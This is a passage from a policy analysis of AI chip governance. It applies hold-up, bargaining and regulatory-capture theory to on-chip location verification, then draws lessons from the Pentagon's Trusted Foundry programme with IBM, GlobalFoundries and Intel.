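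Williamson (1979), in *Transaction-Cost Economics*, describes the same change more generally. Many suppliers can bid for a contract, but once the winner has built special equipment and trained its staff, the relationship becomes a bilateral monopoly, with one buyer facing one seller. Lock-in normally binds both sides, because the supplier's special equipment is worth much less to anyone else and the buyer can't get the product elsewhere on good terms.

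In a location-verification scheme, the government would invest in regulations that assume one maker's report format, staff who know that maker's tools, and agreements with allies who accept its certificates. The landmark servers would tie the government to that maker less, because they could time replies from any chip. A buyer partly chooses how locked in it becomes. Williamson (2009) notes in *Transaction Cost Economics* that a buyer can ask for a more general design and give up some performance. A government could, for example, require a common reply format that any chip maker could implement, even if this meant giving up some of Nvidia's more advanced security features.

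The risk of hold-up is costly even if no supplier attempts it. A buyer who expects hold-up will keep standby facilities and larger stocks than it would otherwise need, or invest less in the relationship. A government that expects it might decide not to build its export rules around on-chip mechanisms.

### Why contracts leave gaps

Williamson gives three reasons why a buyer can't protect itself with a long-term contract that settles everything in advance. The parties can't foresee everything that will happen. For many events that they do foresee, they won't know the right response until the event occurs. And they may later disagree about whether it has occurred. Suppose a contract for location checks requires one check a month, and smugglers learn to relay signals in a way that only a new kind of challenge would expose. The agency would call this a new threat that obliges the maker to update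 its firmware, and the maker might call it network congestion. Both would gain from a sensible update, but each would want as much of the gain as it could get, so they might haggle for months or never raise the matter.

Klein and his co-authors point out that even an enforceable contract can leave the buyer exposed, because the buyer suffers from the delay while the case goes on. A press owner who pulls out the press breaks the law, but the newspaper loses its readers in the meantime. To limit this risk, the parties can agree on arbitration or make each other post bonds. They can also rely on the threat of taking future business elsewhere, which is probably the most common safeguard but a weak one against a sole supplier.

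In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, Grossman and Hart (1986) argue that the owner of an asset makes every decision about it that a contract doesn't assign to someone else. They call this right residual control. If a publisher and a printer agree on one print run and the book sells well, the printer decides whether to print a second, because the printer owns the press. On an AI chip, whoever holds the firmware signing key has most of the residual control. Nvidia could agree to monthly location checks and still decide anything about them that the agreement doesn't cover.

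In their model, two managers each make an investment that the contract can't specify. Later, when they know what needs doing, they renegotiate and split the gains from cooperation equally. The later decision turns out well, because it pays both of them to agree on the best one. The early investment does not, because each manager gives half the weight to what the investment would be worth if the talks failed. If B is a manager's benefit after subtracting the cost of the investment a, the manager invests up to the point where

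½ × (∂B/∂a without a deal) + ½ × (∂B/∂a with a deal) = 0,

whereas the best level for the two together is where ∂B/∂a with a deal equals zero. Suppose one more dollar spent on an enforcement system would return $1.50 if the supplier cooperated and nothing if it didn't. The dollar is worth spending, but the government counts the return as 75 cents and keeps the dollar.

The model also suggests that if a decision matters a great deal to one side and hardly at all to the other, the first side should control it. For chips, this seems to favour dividing the power to sign firmware between the government and the maker. How often a chip must report its location matters to the government and matters little to the maker, while the rest of the firmware affects the chip's speed, its reliability and the maker's trade secrets. The guarantee processor comes close to such a division, because it puts the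 governance rules on a separate processor and requires several parties to sign them. A government that took control of all the firmware would probably do harm, because the maker would have less reason to improve it. The government also could not credibly promise to intervene only when necessary, because residual control covers the powers that nobody can write down in advance.

The evidence for this theory is fairly strong where researchers have tested it. Williamson counts more than 800 empirical tests of transaction-cost economics by 2006 and says the results broadly support it, but he also acknowledges the complaint that economists can explain almost anything after the fact by assuming a suitable transaction cost. The theory's usual remedy, bringing the work in-house, would be hard for a government to apply to AI chips. Few governments could design a competitive one, and private companies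 would still own most of the chips the government wanted to govern.

### A bargaining example

Lock-in creates something to bargain over, but it doesn't determine the price. The usual starting point for working out the price is Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), which compares what each side would get from an agreement with what it would get if the talks failed. Under a few assumptions about fairness and rationality, Nash proved that the two sides should choose the agreement that maximises the product of their gains. When they can pay each other in money, they make equal profits from the agreement.

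Suppose an on-chip mechanism is worth 100 to the government and costs the supplier 20 to provide. The units could be millions of dollars. If the government pays a price p and has no alternative, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Without a deal, both sides get 0.
2. With a deal, the government gains 100 − p and the supplier gains p − 20. Together they gain 80, whatever the price.
3. The product (100 − p)(p − 20) is largest when the two gains are equal, so 100 − p = p − 20.
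4. The price is 60, and each side gains 40.

Now suppose a second source, another firm able to supply the same mechanism, offers it at 35:

1. If talks with the first supplier fail, the government can still get 100 − 35 = 65.
2. Its gain from dealing with the first supplier is therefore (100 − p) − 65, or 35 − p.
3. Setting the gains equal gives 35 − p = p − 20.
4. The price is 27.5. The supplier gains only 7.5, and the government ends up with 72.5.

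The government saves 32.5 without buying anything from the second source. The general formula is

p = (V + C − G + S) ÷ 2,

where V is the mechanism's value to the government, C is its cost to the supplier, and G and S are what the government and the supplier would get without a deal.

| Situation | G | S | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alternative for either side | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Second source at 35 | 65 | 0 | 27.5 |
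| Second source at 70 | 30 | 0 | 45 |
| Supplier's engineers could earn it 30 on other work | 0 | 30 | 75 |
| Government can withhold a licence worth 50 to the supplier, at a cost of 10 to itself | −10 | −50 | 40 |

The fall to 27.5 may be too optimistic. In models where the two sides take turns making offers, an alternative the government could choose affects the price only if it beats what the government would get by staying in the talks. A second source at 35 would leave the government with 65 instead of 40, so the supplier would cut its price to 35, just low enough to keep the government from leaving. A second source at 70 would leave the government with only 30, so the supplier would ignore the threat and the price would stay at 60. The result comes closer to Nash's if the talks might collapse by accident, for example because of a fixed legal deadline, and force the government to use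 the second source. An expensive second source could therefore be worth a lot or nothing, depending on how the negotiation works.

The formula also shows the cost of lock-in. Suppose the government has to spend 30 on rules, training and systems that work only with this supplier. If it bargains first, the mechanism is worth 70 to it after that expense, and the price is (70 + 20) ÷ 2 = 45. If it spends the money first, the 30 is gone whether or not the talks succeed, so the price is 60. The supplier gains 15, half of what the government spent. If the preparation cost 45, the project would still give the two a joint gain of 100 − 20 − 45 = 35. But a government that expected to pay 60 afterwards would lose 5, so it wouldn't start.

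Nash assumed that the two bargainers have equal skill and each knows exactly what the other wants. An agency negotiating with a chip maker rarely knows the maker's costs. If the maker persuades the agency that the mechanism costs 50 when it costs 20, the price rises from 60 to 75.

Money may not even be on the table. A law like the Chip Security Act would impose a duty, with no purchase to set a price for, but the supplier still has things to ask for in return for prompt and competent work. Three of them matter most:

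- **Deadlines.** Only the supplier knows how quickly it could deliver, and every month of delay lets more chips ship without the mechanism.
- **Exemptions.** Suppose that leaving out older chips takes 30 off the mechanism's value to the government and saves the supplier 40 in lost sales. Both could then prefer the exemption to a cash payment. If it saved the supplier only 10, cash would be cheaper, but officials might still choose the exemption because it doesn't appear in any budget.
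- **The technical standard.** If the supplier gets a standard that only its own chips can meet, the second source disappears and the price in the example returns from 27.5 to 60. The supplier would be willing to concede a good deal elsewhere for that.

### What the state can do in return

Unlike Klein's publisher, a government grants export licences, buys computing equipment in bulk and makes the law, so the supplier also depends on the government. In the last row of the table, the threat to withhold a licence cuts the price from 60 to 40, even though carrying it out would cost the government 10. The size of the cut depends on the difference between the supplier's loss and the government's. If withholding the licence also cost the government 50, because its own exporters and allies suffered, the price would be 60 again. The threat works only if the supplier believes the government would carry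 it out.

A legislature can order the supplier to provide the mechanism free, but that doesn't guarantee its quality. The government can check whether a chip responds to a location request, but it will find it much harder to check whether the maker looked hard for ways to fake the response. Like a contract, a statute can't list every aspect of good security engineering.

The state can also commit the hold-up. Klein and his co-authors remark in a footnote that their argument applies to private investment in politically unstable countries, where the government may change the terms once the investor has built the factory. A chip maker could face this from a stable government too. Suppose it spends 20 on hardened silicon because officials have promised easier export licences. If it bargained after spending the money, it would get a price of 50 and a profit of 30, whereas bargaining beforehand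 would have earned it a profit of 40. If the legislature then required the feature without payment, the maker would lose the whole 20. A maker that foresaw this would be reluctant to start, so a scheme depends partly on the government's ability to bind itself. Fixed-term licences, or compensation written into the law, would make the promise more believable.

As with any hold-up, the government's position is strongest before it is committed, which here means before the chips ship. Its position is also strong when sales are slow, when several firms can meet the standard, and when it has jurisdiction over the supplier. The supplier has the advantage once the chips are deployed. Its position also improves when the government would be embarrassed to miss an announced date, or when its products matter so much to the country's own AI companies that nobody believes the government would block them.

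### Capture and the difficulty of proving it

A supplier that can influence what the government asks for can get favourable terms without refusing anything. In the best-known version of this idea, the economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries generally acquire their regulation, which then operates mainly for their benefit, for example by keeping out new competitors. He thought researchers should work out the real purpose of a rule by looking at who gains from it.

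Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, think this method finds capture far too easily, since nearly every rule redistributes income and so benefits someone. They discuss a US safety standard for cotton dust, which the economist W. Kip Viscusi observed large firms no longer asked to change once they had complied, presumably because the cost of complying now kept newcomers out. Carpenter and Moss reply that inertia, the difficulty of changing American law, or broad public support could also explain why the firms stopped asking. A location mandate would raise the same suspicion, because Nvidia could spread the cost of compliance over millions of chips and a startup couldn't. That advantage would be a good reason to look for capture, but it wouldn't prove that capture had occurred.

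In *The politics of government decision-making* (1991), Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole explained how capture might work inside the government. In their model, a legislature depends on an agency that may come to identify with the firm it regulates. Laffont and Tirole reject the view that regulation simply goes to the group willing to pay the most for it. One remedy in the model is to reduce what the firm stands to gain from a friendly agency. For location checks, a public rule would set the reply time that counts as suspicious, because an official who couldn't change the cut-off would have less to offer a chip maker.

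Regulators can be captured without anything like a bribe. Moss and Carpenter's *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention* describes James Kwak's idea of cultural capture, in which officials come to share the industry's view of the world and sincerely believe that helping the firm serves the public. It also describes a model by Nolan McCarty in which regulation is so complex that an agency has to get its information from the firms. The resulting rules can favour the industry even though the agency is pursuing the public interest, and they may still be better for the public than a ban or no regulation.

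McCarty's model fits AI chips closely. An agency that wants to know whether 180 days is long enough for a firmware update, or what an undocumented register on an H100 does, has to ask the company that the answer will affect. It can hire independent engineers, but they would have to work from what the company chose to publish and what they could reverse-engineer. The agency may set a lenient rule because it had no way to know that a stricter one was feasible.

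Carpenter and Moss therefore propose a stricter test. To show capture, a researcher must do three things:

1. State what the public interest requires, in a form that others could show to be wrong.
2. Show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest.
3. Show that the industry intended and worked for this change, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

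The first requirement is the hardest. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests using the aims of statutes that Congress has passed, the President has signed and the courts have upheld. But according to The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, Carpenter and Moss admit that probably no case meets the test without controversy. Their best candidate is the defunct Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to the US airline market, and they consider even that evidence weaker than its reputation suggests.

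The earlier example of a landmark in Osaka shows what the test would demand. A signal in fibre needs at least about 6.8 milliseconds to travel from Shanghai to Osaka, so a chip in Shanghai can't answer a challenge in less than about 13.6 milliseconds, and a strict rule would set the limit there. Suppose an agency meets chip makers several times and then adopts a limit of 24 milliseconds, which a chip in Shanghai could meet over a fast private cable. To show capture, a critic would need a law meant to detect chips diverted to China, a stricter draft from before the meetings, and evidence that the agency loosened the limit because the makers pressed for it. The agency might instead have raised the limit because the strict one produced too many false alarms, and anyone who claims that Nvidia has captured American chip policy has to rule out explanations like this.

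A government can also have conflicting aims. In his chapter of the book, Christopher Carrigan finds that some of the pro-industry pressure on the Minerals Management Service, the agency that oversaw offshore drilling before the Deepwater Horizon spill, came from voters and elected legislators. An export agency faces a similar problem if its government wants both to keep advanced chips from a rival and to have its own companies lead the world market. A lenient decision might then be what elected politicians wanted.

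Capture also varies in degree. Carpenter and Moss call it weak if the rule still does more good than harm, and strong if the public would be better off without the rule or with a completely new one. If a rule brings benefits of 100 and costs 20, lobbying that destroys 50 of the benefits leaves a net gain of 30. This capture is weak, and the sensible response is to repair the rule. Capture becomes strong only when the loss exceeds 80. Carpenter and Moss suspect that weak capture is common and strong capture rare. They also think that firms now press for looser regulation, which they call corrosive capture, more often than for rules that keep competitors out. Corrosive capture is probably the greater worry for chips, since the simplest way for a chip maker to benefit is to get a late deadline and many exemptions.

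### Which assumptions fit AI chips

The assumption that fits AI chips worst is that the supplier has no other buyer who would pay nearly as much. In Klein's example, a publisher who has agreed to pay $5,500 can force the press owner to accept less because the next customer would pay only $3,500. If another publisher were willing to pay $5,400, the first could extort no more than $100. AI chip makers are in a similar position while supply is short. Axios reports that Nvidia has suggested it would take in $1 trillion in revenue from 2025 to 2027. A government order of $10 billion would be 1% of that, and Nvidia could probably sell the same chips to someone else. Bulk buying therefore gives a government much less leverage over AI chip makers than over suppliers of a product that only governments buy.

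The shortage also weakens the threat of refusing an export licence. If Nvidia can sell a refused chip at home for 95% of the foreign price, the refusal costs it only 5% of the sale. In a glut, the same chip might go unsold, and the refusal would cost Nvidia nearly the whole price. But a firm shut out of a large market for years may also lose the developers there to a rival's software, and that loss could be much larger than the missed sales. Still, a government that wants to trade export access for security features should write the conditions into law before it needs them, because it can't count on having strong bargaining power in a boom.

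The example also assumes that another firm could supply exactly the same thing immediately, which is why the government pays 27.5. In practice, customers find Nvidia's combination of hardware, networking and software hard to replace, and a new rival chip would take years to arrive. Rival designers therefore improve the government's position only slowly, and by an amount that depends on how many customers would accept the rival product.

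Avellar and Grunewald put the cost of developing a location check at under $1 million, which is trivial for Nvidia. If a chip maker still resists, it is probably worried about losing sales to customers who don't want a foreign government tracking their hardware, or who fear that the feature could later switch it off. Offering to pay for the engineering would then achieve very little. A requirement that applied equally to every maker might achieve more, because customers would have fewer alternatives, although a supplier outside the scheme could still attract them.

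Finally, Nash's theory covers two bargainers, but chip governance involves more. A mechanism in hardened silicon needs both a designer and a foundry. If either could block it, and the government, designer and foundry split the gain of 80 equally, the government would keep about 27 instead of 40. That figure is only indicative, since bargaining theory gives no single answer for three parties. In practice, a foundry may make whatever its customer orders. A foreign government can also interfere by threatening to exclude chips that carry the mechanism. The supplier's cost of agreeing would then be 20 plus whatever it expected to lose in that market. If the total came to more than 100, no price would be acceptable to both sides.

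## The Pentagon's Trusted Foundry programme

The Pentagon's Trusted Foundry programme is the closest precedent for an AI governance scheme that would rely on a few chip plants. Under the programme, which began in 2004, the Pentagon bought its most sensitive custom chips from a single commercial manufacturer, first IBM and then GlobalFoundries. IBM sold its plants in 2015, and GlobalFoundries stopped developing newer manufacturing processes in 2018. Together, these ordinary business decisions ended the Pentagon's guaranteed access to advanced chips. The comparison is limited because the Pentagon was a very small customer.

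### Why the government stopped relying on its own plant

The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, used to have its own chip plant at its headquarters in Fort Meade, Maryland. National Semiconductor, a commercial chip maker, began running it in 1990. According to Rhea, in *NSA seeking new business for in-house CMOS wafer fab*, the plant represented an investment of more than $200 million, and NSA officials were looking for more customers. Secret chips are made in small batches, and a plant costs almost as much to run half empty as full.

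The plant also aged quickly, because every few years chip makers move to a process that prints smaller transistors, which requires expensive new equipment. The Defense Science Board's *High Performance Microchip Supply* (2005), by a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, called the NSA plant obsolete and the cost of keeping it near the state of the art prohibitive. The government also had a plant at Sandia National Laboratories, but the board thought it poorly suited to the variety and volume of chips the Pentagon needed. Sandia later won accreditation for a process that makes features of 350 nanometres, whereas GAO in 2015 counted only 90 nanometres or less as leading edge.

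Buying on the open market was risky because most leading-edge plants were by then abroad. The board worried that a foreign plant could copy a classified design or add hidden circuitry to a chip, and believed that neither electrical testing nor taking a chip apart could reliably reveal such changes. This reasoning led the Pentagon to trusted fabrication, which controls how chips are made instead of relying on checks of the finished product.

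Deputy Defense Secretary Paul Wolfowitz called for a strategy in 2003 (Blessing, 2025, *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025*). The next year, the Pentagon and the NSA turned to IBM, the only US-based company that could make leading-edge chips under the necessary security. According to a 2006 internal NSA notice in The Intercept's *Snowden Archive*, the aim was to guarantee access to manufacturing for sensitive and classified chips.

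The guarantee had limits. The contract could last up to ten years, but the government renewed it one year at a time. Under its "take-or-pay" terms, the government paid in advance for a fixed amount of production each year and lost whatever it didn't use. IBM promised two years' notice before retiring any manufacturing process, so that weapons programmes could place a last order. The Defense Science Board called such agreements "only a temporary measure" and urged the Pentagon to plan further ahead.

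### What accreditation required

The Trusted Access Program Office, which manages the contract, defines trust as confidence based on assessing the people and processes behind a chip. The Defense Microelectronics Activity, the Pentagon agency that grants accreditation, therefore inspects how a company works and accredits the company and its plant. The chips get no special inspection.

Kristen Baldwin, a Pentagon engineering official, listed the requirements in the House Armed Services Committee's *Assessing DOD's Assured Access to Microelectronics* (2015), the record of a hearing that October. An accredited company must:

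- be able to handle classified information
- keep an unbroken chain of custody over its products
- guard against disruption of supply
- prevent deliberate or accidental changes to a design during manufacture
- protect the design from reverse engineering.

The company and its staff also need security clearances. Pentagon employees work on site at some weapons makers, but Baldwin said they did not do so at the foundries. Aarne and Petrie's plan for AI chips is much stricter, with resident inspectors and random testing.

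None of these requirements addressed whether IBM would stay in the business. Mak (2015), in *Trusted Defense Microelectronics*, presented GAO's findings at the same hearing. Mak said the Pentagon's strategy dealt with keeping malicious content out of chips and preventing leaks of secrets, but ignored the risk of relying on a single source.

The programme was much less robust than its number of accredited suppliers suggested. In 2006 the Pentagon began accrediting makers of older chips, and it later added design, packaging and testing firms. By August 2014 there were 63 accredited suppliers besides IBM, and 15 of them could manufacture chips. None could make chips as advanced as IBM's, and industry officials told GAO that they had made little use of the others. Accreditation did not guarantee orders, so it gave these firms little reason to invest in a more advanced process.

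The rules also covered only a fraction of military chips. From 2012 the Pentagon required weapons programmes to use accredited suppliers for custom chips designed for military use, but not for off-the-shelf chips. Off-the-shelf chips make up most of the chips in critical military systems, according to a workshop participant cited in the National Academies' *Optimizing the Air Force Acquisition Strategy of Secure and Reliable Electronic Components* (2016).

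### How small the orders were

The Defense Science Board estimated in 2005 that military demand made up 1% to 2% of the world's chips. Ten years later, Andre Gudger, the Pentagon official responsible for industrial policy, told the House Armed Services Committee that the share was below 1% and gave the department minimal influence over the industry. The Pentagon was spending about $65 million a year on all its trusted services. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2010) lists one budget line for the programme at $39.5 million in 2009, with about $36 million a year planned from 2011.

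These small sums supported a lot of equipment. A survey found 139 government programmes using the former IBM plants, and 120 of them required trusted manufacture. The chips were designed for IBM's manufacturing processes, and defence contractors told GAO that redesigning them for another manufacturer, if one existed, would take years and cost at least millions of dollars.

The Pentagon depended on IBM much more than IBM depended on the Pentagon, although Williamson noted that lock-in usually makes each side dependent on the other. IBM used the same plants for commercial customers, so losing the Pentagon's orders would hardly have mattered to it.

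There is little sign that IBM used its position to raise prices. The Pentagon reported paying about what a commercial customer with similarly small orders would pay. IBM's bargaining power is easier to see in the length of the contract. IBM was the only bidder in an open competition, and the Pentagon got a one-year contract with annual options. Baldwin explained that this was what IBM had been willing to negotiate. Representative Jackie Speier thought the arrangement left the government in a very bad negotiating position.

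### IBM's exit

IBM's chip manufacturing was losing money, about $750 million a year by Gudger's account. If the whole $65 million went to IBM, the Pentagon would have had to pay about $815 million a year, more than 12 times as much, for the same chips to make the business break even. Gudger said that neither antitrust law nor the rules on foreign investment allowed the government to make a company stay in a business that was losing money.

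In October 2014 IBM announced plans to transfer its plants to GlobalFoundries, and the transfer was complete by July 2015. AMD had spun off its manufacturing arm as GlobalFoundries in 2009. GlobalFoundries operated in the United States but belonged to Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi government investment fund.

The Pentagon had plenty of warning before IBM announced the sale. The Defense Science Board had called for urgent action in 2005, and Representative Joe Wilson noted that the trade press had carried rumours of a sale for about three years. Yet Mak found that the department began to assess the risk and look for alternatives only after the announcement. Mak told the hearing that nobody had felt any urgency because IBM had kept renewing the contract. If the department had started earlier, it could have spread the cost of developing alternatives over many years.

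GAO found no near-term replacement. The Pentagon first estimated that losing the plants would cost it more than $1 billion, but later gave a rough figure in the hundreds of millions in written answers. Building a domestic plant for chips of 65 to 45 nanometres, already several generations old, would have cost between $500 million and $2 billion. Officials asked weapons programmes to budget for lifetime buys, enough chips to last as long as the weapon, but they decided case by case because chips become obsolete quickly and there are thousands of different kinds.

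The Pentagon maintained its supply by transferring IBM's contract to a US subsidiary of GlobalFoundries, which kept much the same staff and processes. The contract assured access until June 2017, with an option to extend, though GAO doubted at the time that access was secure even for the next year.

A programme that the government had set up to avoid foreign manufacturers now relied on plants owned by a foreign state. The Pentagon granted the plants an interim accreditation and added restrictions on visitors, exports and joint business ventures, while a unit of IBM continued to oversee security. The precautions were reasonable, and there is no evidence that GlobalFoundries lobbied for an easier standard, so the case doesn't meet Carpenter and Moss's test for capture. But with no alternative supplier, the Pentagon could hardly have refused the accreditation. A regulator that depended on one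 AI chip plant would face similar pressure if the plant changed hands or failed an inspection.

### GlobalFoundries and the loss of the leading edge

The next warning came in October 2018, when the Potomac Institute for Policy Studies' *Trusted State-of-the-Art Foundry Access* put the Pentagon at "very high risk" of soon losing access to GlobalFoundries' trusted chips. The contract brought in less than 2% of the company's revenue, the company had never been profitable, and either side could leave at each annual renewal. The report found that the Pentagon had no plan for losing the supplier and had not carried out all of the institute's 2015 recommendations.

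The institute compared five alternatives, including buying GlobalFoundries' plants and building a new plant. It preferred split fabrication, in which a commercial plant makes the transistors and a secure government plant adds the wiring that connects them. It had recommended this approach in 2015, so its warning also supported its own proposal.

By then GlobalFoundries had stopped pursuing smaller transistors, having decided in 2018 not to develop processes below 12 nanometres. In 2019 it sold a New York plant to ON Semiconductor. Blessing writes that after this the programme could no longer guarantee the Pentagon state-of-the-art chips.

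This probably overstates how sudden the loss was. Design & Reuse's *U.S. Paves Roads to Trusted Fabs* reports that the government's one trusted GlobalFoundries plant was already limited to 32 nanometres and above, while the best commercial plants had reached 10 nanometres by 2015. The Pentagon was therefore several generations behind before GlobalFoundries made its decision, and afterwards it could no longer catch up through the same supplier. The government had also been planning to gain access to leading-edge processes at several plants by 2019.

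The Potomac Institute's more alarming prediction did not come true. GlobalFoundries kept making the older chips, and in September 2023 the Pentagon gave it a new ten-year contract worth up to $3.1 billion. The company may even have become a steadier supplier by giving up on the most advanced chips, since weapons stay in service for decades and GlobalFoundries now makes its money from older processes.

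The Pentagon can spend up to $3.1 billion under the agreement but has not committed to that amount. According to GlobalFoundries (2023), the first award was $17.3 million, about 0.6% of the maximum. Spending the full amount would average $310 million a year, nearly five times what the Pentagon spent on trusted services in 2015. The Trusted Access Program Office describes the agreement as running on yearly options through 2033, so the Pentagon still renews its main trusted manufacturing contract annually, even after two official inquiries, an outside study and the loss of IBM.

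### From trusting plants to checking chips

With no trusted plant at the leading edge, the Pentagon had to find ways to use plants it didn't trust. A later Defense Science Board task force judged the capital cost of building a Pentagon-owned plant too high, according to Circuits Assembly's *DoD Task Force Says No to Trusted Foundry*. The task force wanted a long-term strategy for using commercial plants without relying exclusively on trust, and more research on defending against tampering.

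The Pentagon's Trusted and Assured Microelectronics programme develops ways to protect chip designs in untrusted plants and to confirm that nobody has altered the chips. NAVSEA, the US Navy's ship and weapons command, leads the technical work. In February 2024 the Pentagon began requiring senior approval for purchases of custom chips from unaccredited suppliers. A further instruction, which Blessing dates to 2025, requires officials to use evidence when they decide whether chips are safe. It aims partly to give programmes more options where no trusted supplier exists.

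The Pentagon changed its policy partly because it had run out of trusted plants, so the change does not show that inspection now works as well as trusted fabrication. Brett Hamilton, a Navy engineer who led this kind of testing, told the House committee in 2015 that "we can't really test our way out of this problem". The largest commercial chip then had 20 billion transistors, and a harmful change might involve only 1,000 of them. Testing has improved since then.

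### Intel and the government's stake

The Pentagon turned to Intel for the newest chips. In 2021 it signed an agreement for Intel to provide foundry services to a prototype programme, and in September 2024 it announced up to $3 billion for Intel under a programme called Secure Enclave. Albon (2024) reported in *Pentagon to oversee $3 billion effort to strengthen microchip supply* that the programme aims to create production capacity for the military's advanced chips. Despite its name, it is unrelated to the secure enclaves inside processors that AI governance proposals would use.

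Through Secure Enclave, the Pentagon paid to create the capacity it wanted, whereas under the 2004 approach it had been a small customer of plants that IBM built for other buyers. Intel values the award at $3.2 billion, about 49 times what the Pentagon spent on trusted services in 2015. The award buys a much more advanced process than IBM's, so the amounts aren't directly comparable, but the difference gives an idea of how much a buyer must spend to be an important customer of a leading-edge manufacturer.

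In August 2025 the US government acquired 9.9% of Intel, receiving 433.3 million shares at $20.47 each, or about $8.9 billion in total. According to Intel, the money came from $5.7 billion in unpaid grants under the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chip plants, and from the $3.2 billion awarded for Secure Enclave. Intel must still meet its Secure Enclave obligations. The government has no board seat or special right to information, and with limited exceptions it must vote with Intel's directors.

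The government did gain some protection against another exit like IBM's. It holds a five-year warrant to buy a further 5% of Intel's shares at $20 each, which it can use only if Intel's stake in its foundry business falls below 51%. When the deal was announced, President Trump valued the government's shares at about $11 billion, or roughly $25 each. At that price, using the warrant would gain the government about $1.2 billion at the expense of Intel's other shareholders.

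This protection is weak in two ways. A company is most likely to sell its foundry when it is in trouble, and if its shares had fallen below $20 by then, the warrant would be worthless. The warrant also applies only to changes of ownership. It might have discouraged IBM's sale, but GlobalFoundries could have stopped at 12 nanometres without triggering it.

The way the government obtained its stake is now in dispute. *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026) describes court papers that WIRED obtained from a lawsuit by Intel shareholder Richard Paisner against Intel's board and the Commerce Department. According to Intel's notes, Commerce lawyer David Shapiro told the company's finance chief in August 2025 not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". A summary given to the directors records that Shapiro accepted they could refuse but warned that "rejection will have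 consequences". The board's minutes describe the proposed terms as unattractive in their current form, and the directors approved the deal two days later.

Paisner calls this extortion. Intel's lawyers reply that the board did negotiate and won better terms, including immediate release of the grants. A federal court is due to hear the case on 10 December 2026. Intel did benefit when the government dropped its rights to reclaim earlier grants and share in profits. But if the court papers are accurate, the episode looks a lot like hold-up by the state. Other chip makers may now want firmer guarantees before building anything at Washington's request.

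The stake also gives the government a financial interest in its own rules. A law requiring AI chips to come from accredited American plants would send orders to the few companies able to make them there, including Intel, and would probably raise the value of the government's shares. The rule might still be a good one, but competitors would have reason to question the government's motive.

In July 2026, Intel completed a defence-backed prototype programme that uses its 18A process (Hsiao, 2026, *Intel Foundry completes US microelectronics prototype program*). A prototype shows that designers can get working chips from the process, but not that Intel can reliably supply them in volume.

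At the end of 2026 the Pentagon has arrangements with two manufacturers, but neither is a backup for the other. GlobalFoundries makes chips of 12 nanometres and larger, and Intel is meant to make the newest ones.

| Arrangement | Size | What keeps the supplier in place |
|---|---|---|
| IBM, from 2004 | Part of about $65 million a year in trusted services by 2015 | Annual renewals, with two years' notice before IBM retired a process |
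| GlobalFoundries, from 2015 | Under 2% of company revenue | Annual renewals, with either side free to leave |
| GlobalFoundries, from 2023 | Up to $3.1 billion over ten years, $17.3 million at first | Annual options through 2033 |
| Intel's Secure Enclave, from 2024 | $3.2 billion | Continuing obligations, and a five-year warrant against a sale of the foundry business |

### How far the case applies to AI chips

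The Trusted Foundry programme shows that a supplier's commercial decision can defeat the purpose of a security programme even when the supplier has done nothing wrong. IBM and GlobalFoundries kept supplying the chips they had agreed to make, and no one found a breach of security. The Pentagon lost its trusted source of leading-edge chips because keeping one required investments that neither company had promised to make.

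IBM's exit is much weaker evidence that a company would leave the market to avoid an AI chip rule. IBM gave up a tiny customer along with a business that was losing money, whereas a rule on AI chips would apply to Nvidia's main product. Even if a location check cost a thousand times what Avellar and Grunewald estimate, and some foreign customers refused to buy chips with the feature, Nvidia would lose far more by leaving the market.

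A firm that cannot afford to leave will probably press for a weaker rule or design a chip that falls just outside it. The Trusted Foundry programme gives almost no evidence about this, because leaving was easier for IBM. It also does not show how well a company obeys a legal duty, because the Pentagon was buying a service and had to accept the terms on offer, whereas a legislature can make a feature a condition of selling the chip.

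A government that required hardened security only in chips bound for a few risky countries, as CNAS suggested for a first version, could face the same problem as the Pentagon. Those chips might be a small product line that the maker could drop, as IBM dropped its defence work. That might suit a government that only wanted to keep chips out of those countries, but one that wanted reports from data centres there would lose them. A requirement that covered every AI chip would avoid this problem, because the maker could not drop the secured chips without dropping all its AI chips.

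Smaller suppliers such as Microchip are also closer to IBM's position. Meeting a regulator's extra demands on its controller for Nvidia boards might cost Microchip more than the sales are worth. If Microchip stopped supplying the controller, the regulator would need another supplier, and Nvidia might have to redesign the board.

The comparison is stronger at the foundry layer. Baldwin told the committee that the number of leading-edge foundries had fallen from about ten to about four in a decade, mainly because each generation of equipment costs more. An accredited plant can remain secure but become useless for AI. GlobalFoundries' American plants hold the Pentagon's highest security rating, but a company designing a frontier AI chip would not use a 12-nanometre process. A scheme that required trusted fabrication would have to accredit new plants with every generation, and the maker could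 stop at any of those steps. Heavy demand for AI chips makes this less likely at TSMC today than it was at IBM in 2014, but it doesn't protect a scheme that relies on a weaker manufacturer.

The Pentagon has kept control where technology changes slowly. All its ammunition contains nitrocellulose, an explosive with only one domestic source. Gudger's office rated the supply as very high risk but saw no need to act, because the government owns the factory and a contractor runs it. Government ownership would not work for AI chips, for the same reason the NSA's plant failed. It could work for parts of a governance scheme that rarely change, such as the landmark servers or the vault that holds a government's own signing key.

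## Statistical and audit evidence from defence suppliers

The Trusted Foundry programme is a single case, and IBM's exit might have been bad luck, but the rest of the US defence industry provides a larger sample. Mergers in the 1990s concentrated some of the Pentagon's markets much more than others, so economists could compare them. The mergers made bidding less competitive but did not clearly raise the cost of major weapons. Government auditors have also seen the internal cost records of a company that specialises in spare parts nobody else makes, and the Pentagon paid more than twice what they considered reasonable for those parts. The difference probably comes from how much each supplier needed the Pentagon's business and how much the Pentagon knew about the supplier's costs.

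### How far the industry narrowed

The Department of Defense's *State of Competition within the Defense Industrial Base* (2022) reports that the number of aerospace and defence prime contractors, the companies that contract directly with the Pentagon for its large weapons, fell from 51 to 5 during the 1990s. The five were Lockheed Martin, Raytheon, General Dynamics, Northrop Grumman and Boeing. The department also counted the suppliers of particular kinds of weapon.

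| Weapon | Suppliers in 1990 | Suppliers in 1998 | Suppliers in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical missiles | 13 | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed-wing aircraft | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Satellites | 8 | 5 | 4 |
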